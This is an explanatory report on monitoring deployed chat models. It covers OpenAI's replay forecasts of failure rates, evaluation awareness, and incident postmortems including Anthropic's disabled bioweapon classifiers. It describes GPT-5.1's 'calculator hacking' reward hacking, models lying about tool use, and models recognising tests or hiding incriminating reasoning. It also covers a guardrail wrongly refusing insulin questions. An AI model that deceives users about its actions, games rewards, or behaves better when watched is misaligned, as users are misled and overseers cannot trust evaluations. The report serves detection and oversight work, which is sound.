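The study covers the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

The judge looked for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others are deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. None of the 20 is wrongful refusal or incoherence, though OpenAI says the method could forecast any property of a model's replies. An airline, for example, could add a judge that checks whether the model forgets what a passenger said earlier, since each replayed conversation already contains those messages.

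OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The published analysis uses the second set, which the team couldn't have fitted to the results but which didn't exist when OpenAI decided to release the model. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out the forecasts long after release.

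### 92% against 54%

When a failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time. Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's usual test set of real messages that made earlier models misbehave, did so 54% of the time.

These percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. The 13 cases come from three releases and involve only disallowed content, because the test set doesn't cover deception. Four of the cases are for GPT-5.4, and replay predicted all four correctly while the test set predicted two.

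The whole gap between replay's 92% and the test set's 54% comes from two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. Three of the test set's six errors concern extremism. Testing turned up no extremist replies from any of the models, so the test set predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues count as wrong. These are real errors, because a test that never finds a fault can't show that the fault is spreading. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the test set seven, and the two cases that account for the difference both concern violent wrongdoing.

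A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, replay predicted the direction of change correctly 20 times and the test set 16 times. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the test set 9, both little better than chance, though getting the direction wrong matters less when the change is small.

### How far off the rates were

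According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 live | GPT-5.2 live |
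|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The last column can also be read as a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 will fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat this forecast, but the data didn't support it (p = 0.66). Judging by the published rates for all 20 faults, the simple forecast, like replay, had a median error of about 1.5x. Its largest error was about 5x, compared with 21x for replay.

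The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and live rates on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the old rates. Almost any sensible guess will correlate well, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others in both versions.

A forecast that repeats the old rate can never predict a change. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled with GPT-5.4, and replay forecast the new rate almost exactly. Replay came closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. It seems reasonable to use the old rate as the default and to investigate wherever replay differs from it.

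Replay also gave better rate estimates than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the team corrected a mistake in that comparison after seeing the live results, and says it shouldn't count as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a fault OpenAI hadn't seen in its earlier models. Someone who asked for the monthly payment on a loan might believe ChatGPT had looked up current rates when it had only multiplied two numbers. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns a shortcut that is rewarded in training but doesn't do what its developers intended.

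Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, so searching old conversations would not have found it. When GPT-5.1 answered messages that users had sent to GPT-5, the fault appeared in its replies, and the automated audit detected it. OpenAI did this after the fact and claims that replay would have exposed the fault before release. The fault was also easy to find, since calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

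For GPT-5.4, the audit of live conversations found no new kind of fault. The team calculates that this rules out any new misaligned behaviour in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. A fault that common would occur about 20 times on average in a sample of 700,000 replies, and almost certainly at least ten times. The calculation assumes that the audit always catches a fault that occurs ten times, but one successful detection isn't enough to establish this.

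Replay had exposed calculator hacking, but it badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do it, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the live rate was 35.2. To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own live conversations. The model and the messages were the same as in live use, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay software. The team also compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to messages from GPT-5.2's users, which isolated the effect of changes in what people wrote. Most of the largest errors came from the replay software. Without the errors it caused, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the system that generated the replayed replies and the one that serves ChatGPT, and it has since fixed that difference.

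Conversations that use tools are harder to replay faithfully. If an airline replays yesterday's request to move a flight, the booking has already changed, and a new model with access to the live database might move the flight again. OpenAI instead has a second model simulate the tools' outputs, guided by the original conversation and records of past tool results. It tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff. When a judge had to say which of two continuations was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra guidance, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

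### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows the method in regular use. OpenAI forecast, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the harassment policy, and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. To predict changes, OpenAI compared replays of the new and old models, so that errors common to both would cancel out. The software had improved by then, and when GPT-5.5 answered its own users' messages again, its rates differed from its live rates by a median factor of only 1.2.

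OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, though, because it had changed the replay software too much in the meantime. It promises to prioritize such checks in future system cards. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old software and judge until the live results are in, even if it already uses better ones for the next model.

### Does the model know that it is a test?

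A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Sign of awareness | Live use | Replay | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asked to classify the conversation, calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests |
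| The reasoning considers how someone oversees or grades it ("metagaming") | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Replay looks very much like live use on all three measures. The 5% of live conversations that GPT-5.2 classified as tests mostly involved homework or users trying out what ChatGPT could do.

There is a real gap between replay and traditional evaluations, but the traditional group included public maths and coding benchmarks, which look like exams. OpenAI notes that many of its safety tests use messages from real traffic and don't have this problem, so the figures are weak evidence about the Challenging Prompts. Replay was also tested under its easiest condition, with GPT-5.2 continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model, and the new model might detect the difference in style.

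The second and third measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which makes a similar comparison for another developer's model, warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also doubts that rates of such mentions are reliable. This problem matters more as models reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. Apollo Research, a testing group quoted by the AI news site Transformer, found so much evaluation awareness in Astra that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

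A change in what a model writes in its reasoning can also distort the forecasts. OpenAI counts a reply under "fabricated facts" only if the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. If a new model stops noting this there, the measured rate will fall even though users receive the same false claims.

Replay also can't remove every clue that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't use these models for yet. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, and a developer has no real conversations of that kind to replay.

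### What replay leaves out

The user in a replayed conversation can't respond to the new reply. Suppose a new model agrees with people slightly too readily. One such reply does little harm, but after 40 of them a man may be convinced that he has refuted Einstein. A replay of his fortieth message uses a history in which the old model kept raising doubts. The new model would never have produced that conversation, and its single reply to it may look harmless.

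Williams and colleagues write that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments, but they give no figures. Most of their 20 faults can occur within one reply, unlike failures that develop gradually over long conversations.

OpenAI has a separate test in which simulated users do respond. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August supplement to the system card, reports that 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages about self-harm met the policy in this test, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. The share that didn't meet it tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the model on live users, and it hasn't yet explained the difference. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the test may exaggerate the failure rate. The live trial may also have contained too few long conversations about self-harm to show the increase.

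Old conversations also lack the requests that a new product will attract. If a chatbot gains the ability to read X-rays, people will start sending it X-rays, and last month's messages will include almost none. Even without a new product, many failure rates in the study varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. The team drew messages from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

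Detecting rare failures requires very large samples. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. For a 95% chance, OpenAI would have to replay about 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling in future versions to reduce that number.

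### One judge for both rates

GPT-5 labelled both the replayed and the live replies, so a change of judge can't explain a difference between the two rates. But this also means the study tests only how well replay predicts GPT-5's verdicts, which may be wrong.

If a model writes 80 harassing replies per 100,000 and the judge misses half of them, the forecast and the live measurement will both be 40. The forecast will look perfect, although the real rate is twice as high. False positives can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. The live rate for extremism with GPT-5.4 was 4.6 per 100,000, and a judge that wrongly flags 5 harmless replies per 100,000 could produce that figure without a single real case. It would flag about as many in the replay, so the two rates would agree.

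OpenAI had validated these judges for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may still be imperfect. A developer could find out how much labeling errors matter by calibrating the judge on human labels from both the replay and live use.

### Repeating the method with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. To test how well this works, OpenAI had its newer models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the failure rates with those in live use.

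Forecasts based on WildChat were still useful, though their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at close to the live rate. Individual forecasts could be far off, however. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate.

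WildChat did worst on the six faults most closely related to tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or about having finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these faults about 37 times as large as for others. A few very rare faults probably account for that ratio, because the average error across all misaligned behaviours was only a factor of 3.6. WildChat did poorly on these six faults because most of the sampled conversations are short. About two thirds contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

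Outside auditors usually can't read a model's reasoning. When the judge couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact, the error roughly tripled, presumably because the doubt often appears only in the reasoning.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing risky conversations, the WildChat ranking was almost identical to the Petri ranking (correlation 0.97). The researchers admit that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, might favour OpenAI's models. The ranking barely changed when they repeated it with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI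 model and could have the same bias.

An outside auditor can therefore make a forecast from WildChat but needs the company's live rates to check it. OpenAI has compared forecasts with live rates only for its own models, and WildChat consists of conversations with its older models. Anthropic and Google would have to run the same comparison on their own traffic to find out whether the forecasts work as well for Claude or Gemini.

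## Investigating an alert and correcting the fault

When a monitoring chart raises an alarm, someone has to find out why the number moved before deciding what to change. Suppose the refusal rate of the airline's assistant doubles on a Tuesday, from 1,000 refusals in 100,000 requests to 2,000, which is far more than chance could explain. Engineers suspect the new release they installed on half of the servers the evening before. But that morning's newspapers also reported that a rival might buy the airline, and that news could also have caused the rise.

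In this invented case, the release may have a faulty classifier that blocks harmless questions about carrying medicines. Or the release may work, and the extra refusals may come from people asking whether to buy the airline's shares, which the assistant correctly refuses to answer because its policy forbids financial advice.

### Five steps

1. The engineers check the measurement. If the logging software had lost 50,000 answered requests, the usual 1,000 refusals would also make up 2% of the total. They compare the log with the servers' own counts and read a few refusals to make sure that they really are refusals.
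2. They find out who is affected by calculating the rate separately for each app, language, release and group of servers. If the release is faulty, the rate is 3% on the servers that have it and 1% on the others. If the news is the cause, the rate is 2% on both.
3. They read 100 random refusals from Tuesday. About half concern insulin, needles or inhalers in one case, and shares in the other.
4. They replay the same requests on both releases, using 10,000 from Tuesday and 10,000 from the week before.
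5. If the release is at fault, they change one component at a time. This release contained a new list of attack patterns, a new system prompt and a new classifier. Added alone to the old release, the patterns leave the refusal rate at 1%, the prompt raises it to 1.2% and the classifier raises it to 2.8%.

The fourth step gives the clearest answer:

| Requests | Release | Refusal rate if the release is faulty | Refusal rate if the news is the cause |
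|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's | Old | 1% | 1% |
| Last week's | New | 3% | 1% |
| Tuesday's | Old | 1% | 2% |
| Tuesday's | New | 3% | 2% |

An operator that keeps no text can instead run both releases side by side on today's traffic, which is enough to test the release.

Engineers may want to roll back the release before they finish the replay, because more passengers' questions about insulin go unanswered every hour. But if news of the takeover is the cause, the refusals will fall anyway once people lose interest in it, and the engineers may conclude that the rollback worked. They would then spend weeks looking for a fault that the release didn't have. They can avoid this mistake by finishing the replay after the rollback.

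In the news case, the guardrail needs no correction. The airline could have the assistant link to its investor page, and staff should note the takeover story on the chart so that nobody investigates when refusals fall a week later.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic had to separate three causes of worse answers from Claude. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that users began to complain of them in early August. At first the company couldn't distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

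| Fault | What happened to replies | Published share of requests | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 August, some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Lower quality | 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | New routing from 4 September |
| From 25 August, some servers had a wrong setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code | None | Rollback on 2 September |
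| In late August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | None | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The first fault became much worse on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its coding tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could get poor answers repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing.

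Anthropic ordinarily checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. These checks didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault is also hard to measure when it affects few replies. If each misrouted reply scored 20 points lower on a benchmark (a hypothetical figure), a fault in 0.8% of replies would lower the average by 0.16 points. Two runs of an unchanged model can easily differ by more than that.

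The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause. Even when complaints spiked on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Its privacy controls also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the replies that people were complaining about.

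Replaying a prompt would not have reliably reproduced the compiler fault either, because the fault depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had solved the underlying problem. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

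Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that the company saw no ongoing issues. The rollout of the new routing finished on 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and on 18 September on Amazon's, so a few customers may still have encountered the fault after that notice. An operator should keep an incident open until it has checked every platform.

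Anthropic has since built evaluations that distinguish working versions from broken ones more reliably. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, where they could catch a routing error, and to develop tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

### Forgetfulness in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar incident in Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Again, three overlapping changes looked like one broad decline, and neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems at first.

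One of them made the assistant incoherent. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it knows why it made each change to the code. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less memory of its decisions, and users noticed that it had become forgetful and repetitive.

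The model hadn't changed, so retraining it would have wasted time. An operator that logs which parts of a conversation reach the model could find such a bug by comparing sessions with and without a long pause. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. When the company later ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty change, the reviewer found the bug using Claude Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. That is encouraging, but the test used code already known to be faulty, so it didn't measure how often the reviewer flags harmless changes.

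One of the other two changes lowered the default amount of reasoning. Anthropic made this change to speed up replies, and reversed it on 7 April after users objected. The other change added an instruction to the system prompt to keep replies short. It had passed several weeks of testing before its release on 16 April. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

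Anthropic says the instruction caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes. Testing each new component alone on the old system can miss such a problem, because two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. Removing components one at a time from the complete new system, as these engineers did, can reveal such combinations.

### A guardrail that was off for eleven months

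Users notice bad answers, but few will complain that a guardrail failed to block their requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without adequate screening.

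The software marked this traffic with a flag meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of the requests that the classifiers would have stopped. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect also matter. Sending known test requests through the contractors' own route could have exposed this mistake on the first day.

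Anthropic had to search the old transcripts instead. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message a person had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes.

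The small sample of red-teaming transcripts is a weakness because 30 clean transcripts are still compatible with up to about 34 concerning ones among the 378. Anthropic acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, and that this person's transcripts would look like everyone else's in the group. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but believes "there is an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

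### Choosing a correction

Once engineers know the cause, they choose a correction, and most corrections reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Suppose the airline's new release is faulty. The airline receives 100,000 requests a day, and 900 of them break the policy. The old release blocks 800 of these and refuses 200 legitimate requests. The new one blocks 850 but refuses 2,150 legitimate requests. The table shows invented results for each correction.

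| Correction | Wrongful refusals a day | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the new release on all servers | 2,150 | 50 |
| Rollback to the old release | 200 | 100 |
| Higher score limit for the new classifier | 330 | 130 |
| New release on only 5% of traffic | 298 | 98 |
| Retrained classifier | 250 | 60 |

A rollback is usually the safest first step, because engineers already know how the old version behaves. But it also brings back the old version's errors, which in this case means 50 more misses a day. An airline that installed the new release to protect passengers' personal details might not accept that for long. A rollback is only possible if the old version still exists, which an operator can't count on when a supplier replaces the model.

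Changing the score limit takes minutes, but it affects every subject. A limit high enough to let questions about insulin through also lets through requests for other passengers' bookings that score in the same range. In this example, the higher limit is worse than a rollback on both counts.

Retraining can correct the classifier's verdicts on medicines and leave its other verdicts mostly unchanged, but it is slow. The retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 arrived about eight weeks after the model's launch. Retraining can also overcorrect if the new training examples contain only harmless questions about medicines, because the classifier may learn to pass anything that mentions one.

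Changing the system prompt is also quick, but it affects only the model. It would not help the airline, whose separate classifier blocks the question before it reaches the model. If the model itself refuses too often, telling it to be more helpful about medicines may also lead it to recommend doses.

Prompt changes can be useful while a better correction is being prepared. OpenAI used one to limit the damage from its GPT-4o update before the rollback. Anthropic described a similar approach to newly discovered ways around its safeguards in plans from October 2024, which it still publishes with its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). It would retrain and test its classifiers quickly, use the prompt to reinforce the model's limits if it couldn't retrain them immediately, and pass difficult cases to human reviewers. A stricter prompt reduces misses but causes more wrongful refusals,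 so someone should set a date for removing it.

In a restricted rollout, the new release handles only a small share of traffic at first. At 5%, the faulty release would refuse about 150 requests a day, compared with 50 for the old one, so engineers would notice within a day. Misses on that traffic would fall from five a day to two or three, which they wouldn't notice. To detect that change, they would need to keep the trial running and have people read conversations that the guardrail let through.

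An operator can also exempt particular users. OpenAI runs a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets approved people and organisations do security work that its automated checks might mistake for an attack. This removes wrongful blocks for the people they affect most and limits any additional missed misuse to that group. But the contractors' internal flag at Anthropic was also an exemption, so an exemption should switch off only the block and leave the classifier and its log running. The operator can then still find misuse afterwards.

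### Turning failures into permanent tests

After correcting a fault, engineers can add a test for it that every later release has to pass. For example, after the incident with misplaced Thai and Chinese characters, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Engineers also need to test such a check on replies where the characters are correct, or it might reject a good reply to someone who asked how to say hello in Thai.

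The airline would likewise add to its tests questions about insulin that the assistant must answer and requests about other people's bookings that it must refuse. If engineers kept only the insulin questions, they might make the guardrail more lenient after each complaint and never notice that it was failing to block more and more of the requests it should. Engineers should rewrite real messages so that the tests don't preserve a passenger's medical details.

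A new test has to fail on the faulty version, or it may not detect the fault. If the faulty release refuses an insulin question 30% of the time, engineers need nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. The test also has to recreate the conditions of the failure. A test for the Claude Code bug would have to simulate a session that had been idle for over an hour, because the bug never appeared in a new session.

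### Legal duties to monitor and report

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, and to document how they do this. It covers a chat system only if the system counts as high-risk, so it would normally apply to an assistant that screens job applicants but not to one that rebooks flights. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

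California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026 to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation. It excludes bots used only for customer service. An operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users at risk to crisis services, and must publish the protocol's details.

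From 1 July 2027, operators must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual count of the crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The first reports would cover 2026, so operators should already be counting. The count doesn't measure how well a guardrail works, because a chatbot that gives hotline numbers to people who don't need them will issue more referrals than one that gives them only in a crisis.
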